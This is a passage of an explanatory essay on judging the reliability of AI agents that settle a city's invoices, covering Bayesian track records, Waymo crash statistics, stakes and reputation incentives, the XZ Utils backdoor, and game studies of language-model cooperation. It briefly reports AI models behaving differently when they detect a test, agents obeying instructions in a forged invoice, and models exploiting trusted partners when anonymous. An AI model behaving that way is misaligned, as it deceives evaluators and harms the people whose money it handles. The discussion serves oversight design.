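Let θ be the agent's true success rate, which nobody knows. Before seeing any results, treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the tasks are independent and θ stays the same, the probability of a particular sequence of *s* successes and *f* failures is

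θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ.

Because the prior is flat, Bayes' rule makes the updated probability of each value of θ proportional to this same expression. The resulting curve is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. Its average is the area under θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᶠ divided by the area under θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the area under θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ between 0 and 1 equals *a*! *b*! ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)!, so almost everything cancels and leaves

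*expected success rate = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)*.

An agent's estimated reliability is the share of successes in its record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. In an example from Jøsang and Ismail, an agent has seven successes and one failure, so the estimate is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

The curve also shows how uncertain the estimate is. One useful summary is the lower 5% bound. The true rate has only a 5% chance of being below this value.

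| Record | Raw rate | Expected rate | Lower 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 | 1.000 | 0.917 | about 0.76 |
| 980 successes in 1,000 | 0.980 | 0.979 | about 0.97 |

The agent with the long record now does better on both measures, and its lead is much larger on the lower bound. The city should use the expected rate to budget for many small errors, and the lower bound when a wrong decision about the agent would be expensive.

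A uniform prior describes invoice agents poorly, though, because it gives an untested agent even odds of getting more than half its invoices wrong. As an illustration, if earlier agents got about 2% wrong, the city could start each newcomer with 98 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures. Ten clean invoices would then raise the estimate only from 0.980 to 0.982. This prior is more realistic, but a bad newcomer benefits from its predecessors' work until its own errors outweigh the imaginary record. The choice of prior matters most when the real record is short or failures are very rare.

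Jøsang and Ismail also let an outcome count partly as a success and partly as a failure, and they suggest giving valuable transactions more weight so that trivial ones can't dominate the score. But if the city counts one €50,000 invoice as a hundred ordinary ones, the bounds narrow as if it had watched a hundred tasks instead of one. It would do better to keep a separate record for large invoices, even though it will contain few cases.

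### How fast to forget

The formula assumes that θ never changes. Agents do change, sometimes without the city knowing, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the existing totals of successes and failures by λ. With λ = 1 all outcomes count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest counts. For values in between, the total weight of the record cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − λ) outcomes, so λ = 0.99 limits the record to the equivalent of 100 tasks.

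Suppose an agent settles about 1,300 invoices a month and its error rate jumps from 0.2% to 2% (illustrative figures). With λ = 0.9999, the estimated error rate takes about 5,900 more invoices, or over four months, to reach 1%. With λ = 0.99, it takes about 60 invoices on average, or a day or two. But each error then raises the estimate by a percentage point, so a steady agent with a 0.2% error rate would set off two or three false alarms a month. Lowering λ makes the estimate less stale but noisier, and no value avoids both problems.

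A designer can keep two estimates of an agent's reliability. *AECG* (2026), a system that tracks how well AI agents' stored skills work, gives each skill a slow record that accumulates all results and a fast one that discounts old results. A gap between them suggests that something has changed. The city could set an agent's ordinary limits by the slow estimate and use the fast one only to decide when to investigate.

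A recent implementation forgets very quickly. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service where AI agents look up websites, software tools and other agents before using them and rate them afterwards. Each rating loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also calculates a confidence value,

*c = n ÷ (n + 3)*,

where *n* is the remaining weight of the ratings. Its published score is *c* times the Beta average plus (1 − *c*) times 0.5, so a score with little behind it stays close to neutral. One worst-possible rating of something new lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

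An agent with perfect ratings and a combined weight of 30 has a score of 0.93. After fifteen days with no new ratings, the weight is below 1, the score has fallen to 0.54, and the confidence is too low for Cairn to recommend the agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, instead shrinks the evidence for and against an inactive agent in the same proportion, which leaves the expected score unchanged but makes it less certain. This seems better for the city. A supplier whose contract pauses for August has given no sign of getting worse, though the city should be less sure of it in September.

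Cairn's three-day half-life may suit web services that break without warning, but it would be far too short for invoices. In an illustrative case, an agent that settles 44 invoices a day would never have more than about 190 invoices' worth of evidence, which is too little to tell an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.5%.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations that included agents which always gave wrong answers. For agents that were right only some of the time, final scores came within 0.017 of true accuracy on average. How well the system detected the always-wrong agents depended heavily on how it assigned tasks. Detection was measured with F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing these agents and wrongly flagging others. F1 was 1.00 when the system assigned tasks at random and 0.94 when it gave better-rated agents more of them. It fell to 0.07 when only agents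 above a fixed score and confidence received work, because the others no longer got tasks that would have shown how reliable they were. A city learns nothing more about an agent once it stops using it, so it may want to keep sending a doubtful agent old invoices whose answers it already knows.

### What a clean record proves

Some failures are so serious that the city wants to see none. Suppose an agent has handled *n* independent tasks without one such failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run, set this equal to 5%:

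*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*.

By the rule of three, *n* tasks in a row without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, the city needs about 30,000 clean tasks. At an illustrative 16,000 invoices a year, one agent would take nearly two years to reach that number.

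A task counts towards the roughly 30,000 required trials only if someone would have noticed a failure. If auditors examine 5% of the invoices closely enough to detect a well-made forgery, the agent accumulates 800 useful trials a year and needs more than 37 years to reach that total. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

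### The driverless-car record

That distance now looks achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Reaching 275 million would not be enough to pass RAND's test, which also requires that nobody die in a crash over that distance. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Miles driven by older versions of the software are also weaker evidence about the current version.

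Researchers have got answers sooner by counting harms that are more common than deaths. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with rates of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same places, on the same kinds of road and in the same kinds of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent than among human drivers, though 56.7 million miles might be too few to detect a moderate increase in the rarer types.

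Later figures have not yet been peer reviewed. Waymo's own count to June 2026 shows 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. A preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, is more independent. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took every driverless-car operator's crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and narrowed 977 incidents to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each narrative and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of the crashes to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

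With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true Waymo rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate. The estimate also depends on judgements made in reading the crash narratives, which could be wrong, and on mileage reported by the company. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't rely on the operator's crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Because these methods have different weaknesses and still agree closely, the general conclusion is fairly safe for the places and years they cover.

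Reading the narratives was laborious but necessary because human drivers and driverless-car companies had followed different reporting rules. Human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes, while until 2025 the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The city faces the same problem if it compares an agent with its own clerks. If auditors check every payment the agent makes but hear about a clerk's mistake only when a vendor complains, the clerk will look more reliable even if both make mistakes equally often.

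### When the estimate misleads

A sound estimate can still be wrong for the decision at hand, because conditions may have changed since the agent earned its record. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where the service was new and the sample small, it was 4% above. Human drivers also differ between cities, so the cars' performance explains only part of the spread. But applying the overall reduction of 68% to San Francisco would have predicted about half as many crashes as actually happened.

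For invoices, conditions might change because of a new accounting law, the year-end rush, or a department using the agent for the first time. The city can look for problems in advance by testing the agent on rare and difficult cases. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* does this for driverless cars with 118 selected situations of 15 seconds each. It weights the passes and failures to estimate a crash rate without billions of miles of driving. The estimate's accuracy depends on the weights and the choice of situations, and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

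The formulas also assume that tasks are independent, which can be badly wrong when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose, for illustration, that all three suppliers' agents run on the same model, and that on one day in 500 a change in document formats makes every copy misread every invoice. The long-run error rate is 0.2%, but the city has about a 48% chance of going a whole year without such a day. It would then have 48,000 clean invoices, and the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.006%, some thirty times too low. The city should instead count the 365 days it has observed, which gives a limit of 3 ÷ 365, or about 0.8%. Whenever a common cause could make many tasks fail together, the right number of trials is the number of separate occasions on which that cause could have appeared.

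Another distortion arises when agents can choose their work. Take two agents that each handle 1,000 invoices (illustrative):

| | Errors on routine invoices | Errors on hard invoices | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 in 900 (1.0%) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 2.9% |
| Agent B | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 50 in 500 (10%) | 5.4% |

Agent B makes fewer errors than Agent A on each type of invoice, but its overall error rate is nearly twice as high because it accepted more of the hard ones. The city can correct for this by applying each agent's two error rates to the city's own mix of invoices. If 80% of them are routine, it should expect an error rate of 4.8% from Agent A and about 2.6% from Agent B. It should also assign invoices at random within each type, because the correction fails if a supplier can pick the easiest of the "hard" invoices.

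Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks, plus 30 security audits with 85% success under expert review. For a security audit of software that manages $10 million, their system ignores the debugging records. It also gives the first agent little credit for ten security audits that only an automated scanner had checked. Separate cards prevent easy tasks from inflating the score for hard ones, but each card then contains less evidence. Ignoring related work seems too strict. The city could use an agent's general record to set the prior for a new kind of invoice, with a small enough weight that a few dozen results on those invoices outweigh it.

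Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. Suppose one agent errs on 2% of invoices and each error costs €50 on average, for an expected loss of €1 per invoice. Another errs on only 0.1%, but one in twenty of its errors costs €100,000, so its expected loss from these errors alone is €5 per invoice. Such severe errors occur on average once in 20,000 invoices, so at 16,000 invoices a year the agent has about a 45% chance of completing its first year without one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that AI agents commonly follow this pattern, in which most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. No track record the city could afford to collect would rule out such failures, so it has to limit how much it can lose on a single payment. A reputation score is even less help against a supplier that behaves well until a large payment makes cheating worthwhile.

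### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

An average success rate also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings.

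Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their measure of consistent outcomes on that task is

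*(2p − 1)²*.

The consistency score equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two agents with 80% accuracy can have different scores. If one always solves the same four tasks in five and never solves the fifth, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of solving each task, its consistency is 0.36. A city could learn which invoices the first agent can't handle and send those to a clerk, but it would have to check everything the second agent does. High consistency isn't good by itself, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

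Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy improved greatly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions.

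Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed 80% confidence, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But they did not reliably improve at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, and on GAIA some got worse. The city needs both abilities. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every invoice and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't tell from its reports which invoices to check.

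Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The newest models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in every model, which is a concern for anyone planning to let such agents pay invoices.

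The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one surrounding program for each, and it used a language model to judge safety violations. The airline set has only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one and found that agents looked noticeably better calibrated on the corrected tasks, since a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Given these limits, the exact scores are weak evidence of how a given agent would do on a city's invoices.

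The method carries over more easily. The city can run the agent five times on each of 200 old invoices whose correct answers it has verified, then repeat the test with reworded instructions and with a vendor database that sometimes fails to respond. How strict the city should be depends on what happens to the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

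## Making honest conduct pay better than betrayal

A supplier that plans to steal can choose when to do it, and it may have made ten thousand honest payments only so that the city would trust it with a large one. The city therefore has to estimate how much the supplier would gain from honesty and from betrayal, because counting past errors won't reveal such a plan.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a supplier makes a profit of *h* in each period as long as it behaves. It values a euro next period at only *d* euros today, where *d* is less than 1, because it is impatient or because the contract might end. Staying honest is then worth

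*V = h + dh + d²h + … = h ÷ (1 − d)*.

If the supplier betrays the city, it gets *G* in that period instead of its usual profit, and it forfeits its stake, *S*. It can then return under a new identity, as the discussion of cheap pseudonyms showed. Let *r* be the share of *V* that the new identity is worth. That income starts one period later, so today it is worth *d·r·V*. Honesty pays at least as well as betrayal if

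*V ≥ G + d·r·V − S*.

Moving the terms around gives the largest gain from betrayal that the supplier would turn down:

*G ≤ (1 − d·r)·V + S*.

Take an invoice supplier with a profit of €100 a month and *d* = 0.95, so that *V* is €2,000 (all figures are illustrative).

| Share of value regained under a new identity | Stake | Largest gain it would turn down |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | €2,000 |
| 90% | None | €290 |
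| 90% | €1,000 | €1,290 |

If cheating would end its business, the supplier stays honest unless it can take more than €2,000. If it can get 90% of its business back under another name, it loses so little by cheating that €290 is enough to tempt it. The supplier could have the same record in all three rows.

The condition assumes that the city always discovers a betrayal. If it discovers only a share *q* of them, the limit becomes

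*G ≤ [1 − d(1 − q(1 − r))]·V + q·S*.

If *q* is one half, the limit in the last row falls from €1,290 to €695. If *q* is zero, it falls to €100, the ordinary monthly profit, no matter how large the stake is.

The condition shows which temptations the city can expose a supplier to without relying on the supplier's conscience. It doesn't account for the many suppliers who would refuse to steal however much they could gain.

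### Why a growing reputation can make things worse

A supplier with a good record gets more work. That raises *V*, which helps, but it also raises *G*, because more money passes through the supplier's hands.

Suppose a supplier earns €1 for every €100 it handles and could divert €30 of every €100 before anyone noticed (again illustrative). At €10,000 a month it earns €100, its future earnings are worth €2,000, and it could steal €3,000. That is €1,000 more than its future earnings, but stealing would also cost it €1,500 in legal fees, so it stays honest. After a good year the city doubles its work. Its future earnings are now worth €4,000, and it could steal €6,000. The difference is now €2,000 and the legal fees are still €1,500, so the supplier steals. The city created the temptation by rewarding the supplier with more work, even though the supplier's character hadn't changed.

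Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this effect in a mathematical model of markets for AI agents. An agent's record has two parts, its average score and the amount of evidence behind that score, and both attract business. In each period the agent either works honestly and decides how much effort to make, or takes a share of the money entrusted to it and starts again with a poor record. Gatta and colleagues prove that a better record is never worth less to the agent. Whether it also makes the agent more honest depends on the numbers. If records change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation whenever

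*share that the agent can steal > fee ÷ (1 − d)*,

where the fee is the agent's income per euro handled. The left side is what it can take from each euro today, and the right side is what it would earn on that euro if it stayed honest forever.

In their baseline example, an agent can steal 70% of the funds it handles and earns a fee of 6%. When *d* is 0.95, the right side is 1.2 and a better reputation makes the agent more reluctant to cheat, but when *d* is 0.9, the right side falls to 0.6 and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. In that case, their formula implies that the agent should stay honest until it handles about 45% of the largest possible volume, and steal above that.

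They also compare two ways of treating an agent that cheats. It can keep its name, with the betrayal entering its average as one bad rating, or it can be forced to start again from almost nothing. The forced restart generally left fewer situations in which an agent would gain from betrayal. If the city recorded theft as just another error, it would hardly punish it, because a single diverted payment among 16,000 invoices would raise a supplier's error rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

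The model has no chance events or dishonest raters, and nobody has fitted it to a real market, so its exact thresholds mean little for a particular city. But the mechanism requires only that trust brings in more money and that the agent can take the money.

### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, small, useful improvements. In 2022 several accounts with almost no other history complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

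The XZ Utils releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The attacker had hidden parts of it in files disguised as test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the code had reached several test and development versions of Linux, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

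The honesty condition failed from the start. Jia Tan earned no money from the project, so had little future income to lose, and had no stake to forfeit. The name was probably a pseudonym that its user could drop without losing anything. Betrayal, however, could have given the attacker access to a vast number of computers. No record, however long, could have made honesty the better choice for the attacker. Anyone who applied the rule of three to Jia Tan's contributions would have grown more confident every month, while each good contribution brought the attacker closer to controlling the releases.

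Most volunteers with such a record are sincere, and free software depends on them, so treating every helpful stranger as a spy would be a mistake. The problem was that one trusted person could publish a release that almost nobody else would inspect. Freund found the backdoor by examining what the software did. A limit on how much one person can release alone (an exposure cap) would have helped regardless of who that person was.

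### What a stake costs honest suppliers

A stake directly increases what a supplier loses by betrayal, but it also costs an honest supplier money, because the supplier can't use the deposit for anything else. Suppose the city takes a €1,000 deposit from the supplier in the first example. If the money could have earned 2% a month elsewhere, the supplier's monthly profit falls from €100 to €80, and *V* falls from €2,000 to €1,600. The table gives the largest gain from betrayal that the supplier would turn down at different capital costs (illustrative figures).

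| Deposit and its monthly cost | If a new identity regains nothing | If it regains 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | €2,000 | €290 |
| €1,000 at no cost | €3,000 | €1,290 |
| €1,000 at 2% | €2,600 | €1,232 |
| €1,000 at 5% | €2,000 | €1,145 |
| €1,000 at 6% | €1,800 | €1,116 |

In the middle column, a deposit that costs 5% a month achieves nothing, and one that costs 6% does harm. With *d* at 0.95, paying 5% of €1,000 every month forever is as bad as losing the €1,000 once. Above that rate, an honest supplier loses more by keeping the deposit in place than a cheat loses by forfeiting it. In the right-hand column, where a fresh start is cheap, the deposit raises the limit several times over at every rate shown, so deposits are most useful where reputation is weakest.

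Gatta and colleagues find the same threshold in their model, where the stake is a fixed share of the money that the agent handles. If the cost of capital per period is below 1 − *d*, a larger stake always reduces temptation. If the cost is higher, a larger stake can increase the temptation of agents that handle a lot of money. They also prove, for the limiting case in which records don't change, that a larger stake never makes an honest agent betray. The proof assumes that a euro of stake costs the agent less per period than the agent earns on a euro of business. That assumption could fail for an agent that pays invoices, since its fee may be well under 1% of the sums it handles. Gatta and colleagues leave that case for future work and suggest that stakes could be counterproductive there.

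Stakes can also reduce quality. Gatta and colleagues find that a higher stake never increases effort among agents that stay honest, and may lower it. Good work brings in more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so the agent gains less from doing well. By the same logic, a flat deposit wouldn't discourage effort, but it would protect the city less as the supplier's volume grew.

The city should therefore ask for the smallest stake that works, which can be lower when reputation also discourages betrayal. With the baseline figures and a 3% capital cost, a stake would have to be about 61% of the money handled to make theft unprofitable within a single period, ignoring the future and the cost of effort. In a simulation with *d* at 0.9, a 30% stake was enough to remove every situation in which betrayal was profitable. Paying interest on the deposit also helps, because it lowers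 the cost of honesty without changing the penalty for cheating.

### The last month of the contract

All these figures assume that the supplier always has a future with the city. In the last month of a contract that it doesn't expect to renew, *V* is just that month's profit, so the supplier would turn down only gains up to *h + S*. In the example, that limit is €100 without a stake and €1,100 with one, if the stake costs nothing to hold. The city should therefore keep the deposit until it has audited the final month and avoid giving a departing supplier its largest payments.

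A known end date could in theory weaken the incentive to behave well long before that date arrives. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in a fixed number of towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain decides whether to start a price war, which loses money there but might frighten off later rivals. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain won't fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would frighten nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Likewise, a purely self-interested supplier on a twelve-month contract would have no reputation worth protecting, even in the first month.

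Real firms do build reputations, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains how they could. The paper adds a little uncertainty about the chain's motives, such as a small chance that it likes price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight its early rivals, because giving in would reveal that it is ordinary. It stops fighting only near the end, when too few rivals remain to make its reputation worth protecting.

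In the city's case, a supplier that would steal for a large enough gain imitates one that never would. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of suppliers would never steal and the other 10% are waiting for a good opportunity. If all the waiting suppliers behave until December, the probability that a given supplier is honest is still 90% after eleven clean months. If half of them give in to a smaller temptation and the city catches them, the probability that a supplier with a clean record is honest rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 95%. The city should therefore record how often each supplier had a real chance to steal, as well as the number of invoices settled.

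A supplier can't imitate a careful one forever if the city watches imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that it would have no reason to maintain if others knew its true motives. When the city is almost sure that a supplier is careful, it puts a bad month down to luck, so the supplier can save a little on testing at almost no risk. But evidence of the lapses builds up over time. For illustration, if the supplier lets its agent's error rate slip from 0.2% to 0.3%, the city should expect about four errors in a month's 1,300 invoices instead of two or three, a difference nobody would notice. Over two years it should expect about 94 errors instead of 62, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

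Under the theorem, a reputation that hides bad incentives eventually wears out, but this result concerns the very long run, and a supplier could profit from its old reputation for years before the city caught on. Reputations that rest on good incentives can still last, because a supplier that does better by being honest can stay honest even when everyone knows it cares only about money.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

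The more customers will pay for a good record, the more a supplier loses by betraying them. Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood measured this in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer in old postcards sold matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new names created for the experiment. He described, packed and posted everything himself, so the main difference buyers could see was the seller's history. They were willing to pay about 8% more when he sold under his established name.

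Even a premium that small can help keep a dealer honest, because losing it comes straight out of his profit. If an established dealer sells a lot for €100 and it costs him €80, he makes €20. Under a new name he would get about €92 and make €12, or 60% as much. With *r* = 0.6 and *V* = €2,000, the honesty condition implies that he would turn down gains of up to €860 (the costs and *V* are illustrative). This estimate is cautious in that he would also sell less under a new name at first, but he would regain the premium as the new name aged.

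The same team also gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Cabral and Hortaçsu, in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), followed sellers over time and found that weekly sales grew by 5% on average before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. The two results are compatible. Buyers may already have discounted a seller with almost no history, whereas a seller with a spotless record had more to lose. The first study also measured price, while the second measured sales growth. The second study was observational, so part of the fall in sales may have come from a decline in service that also caused the negative rating.

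They also found that later negative ratings came about 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. One would expect this if sellers took less care once they had less reputation to protect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a good name before they left, as the theory of the last month predicts, though others may have been running a failing business badly. Either way, the city should watch a supplier more closely after its first serious lapse and when it seems likely to leave.

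### Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

The honesty condition assumes someone who wants profit and looks ahead. AI agents may not behave like this, and three studies from 2026 tested them in simple games.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They then changed the rules in several ways and scored the results on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

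| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no extra rules | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's history and the histories of its past partners | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's history only | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| Players can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

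Tewolde and colleagues proved that nearly all of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences come from how the models played. Reputation helped, but much less than repeated dealings with the same partner. Models that saw a partner's history cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Reputation also worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely, although the theory predicts the opposite. The results varied considerably between games, and the study repeated each combination of models only three times, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, the most successful rule was the one closest to a stake, in which bad conduct costs money under a prior agreement.

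A second study found a much stronger effect. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a game in which one agent can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two agents meet twice. After each turn the receiver can post a public message about the giver, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Suppose agents help only those who have never refused. A giver that pays *c* now can then expect *b* in the next round, which is worth *d·b* today, and the same exchange repeats every two rounds. Giving therefore pays if *d·b ≥ c*, or

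*d ≥ c ÷ b*.

This is a simple case of the honesty condition, in which an agent that refuses once loses all future help.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in a version of the game with no fixed end. Without the public messages, six of the models never gave, and the highest rate of giving was 36%. With the messages, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were especially sensitive to the incentives. They mostly refused to give if they knew when the game would end, and they gave more when the instructions put a higher value on the future. Some of the ordinary chat models gave even when it didn't benefit them.

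Agents in the gossip study also gave less and less to a newcomer that always refused. When the researchers added two agents that falsely praised each other and slandered the rest, the honest agents still did better than the pair in most cases. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, unless the agents knew in advance which number meant good.

The two studies used different models and games, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can learn how to treat someone directly from a critical message, but has to work it out from a list of past moves. In *CoopEval*, adding more history made the models less cooperative. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. They show mathematically that group cooperation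 is most stable when members help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and hold back if one member has a bad one. Language models became more punitive when they had more information about others, but did not fully follow this rule.

The third study separates an agent's reaction to others' reputations from its concern for its own. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play a series of one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each partner had a public score between −5 and +5. In half of the rounds, the researchers told the model that future partners would see its choice, and in the other half they told it that its choice was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring partners 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. For models trained mainly to follow instructions, the gap was 37 points.

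The promise of publicity had a much smaller effect, raising cooperation by about 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the others. In anonymous rounds, the reasoning models sometimes betrayed a partner with the top score more often than one with the next-best score, perhaps because the top scorer seemed safe to exploit. So these models readily used other agents' reputations but did much less to protect their own. However, no future partner existed, and the models were far smaller than the ones a supplier would probably use, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

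### The agent's response and the operator's incentive

The models in these games responded to points because they were instructed to collect them. An invoice agent has no such instruction, and *h*, *V* and *S* all belong to its operator, so the city should apply the honesty condition to the operator. The city also needs separate evidence on how the agent behaves.

The operator can change how far ahead the agent seems to look. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. In a longer game, one reasoning model cooperated with generous partners 53 percentage points more often than with exploitative ones without the reminder, and 80 points more often with it. A model trained mainly to follow instructions did not improve. If one sentence can change an agent's behavior this much, the city can't treat its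 patience as a fixed trait.

An agent that behaves well in every test therefore gives the city little protection against its operator, who can rewrite the instructions once betrayal becomes profitable. An operator with excellent incentives may also run an agent that misbehaves against the operator's wishes, for instance by following instructions in a forged invoice. The operator gains nothing from such a theft, so *G* doesn't enter the calculation, and the city's protection depends on whether the operator has reason to prevent the theft.

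Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier's agent in the first example diverts a payment and the supplier can regain 90% of its business. The supplier loses a tenth of its future profits from next month on, or 0.95 × 0.1 × €2,000 = €190. If extra testing would cut the chance of such a theft this month by two percentage points, the supplier should be willing to spend up to €3.80 on it. If the supplier would also forfeit a €1,000 deposit, assumed to cost nothing to hold, that limit rises to €23.80. A stake can make an operator more careful as well as more honest, provided the contract lets the city keep the money even when the operator meant no harm.

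## Collecting ratings that can be trusted

A deposit gives a supplier a reason to behave once the city has hired it, but it reveals little about a supplier the city has never used. To learn about a new supplier, the city has to ask others, such as neighbouring towns that use the same agent and vendors whose invoices the agent has paid. Their reports can add a great deal of evidence, but the city can't check most of them, and the people who send them have interests of their own.

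### Who rates and who stays silent

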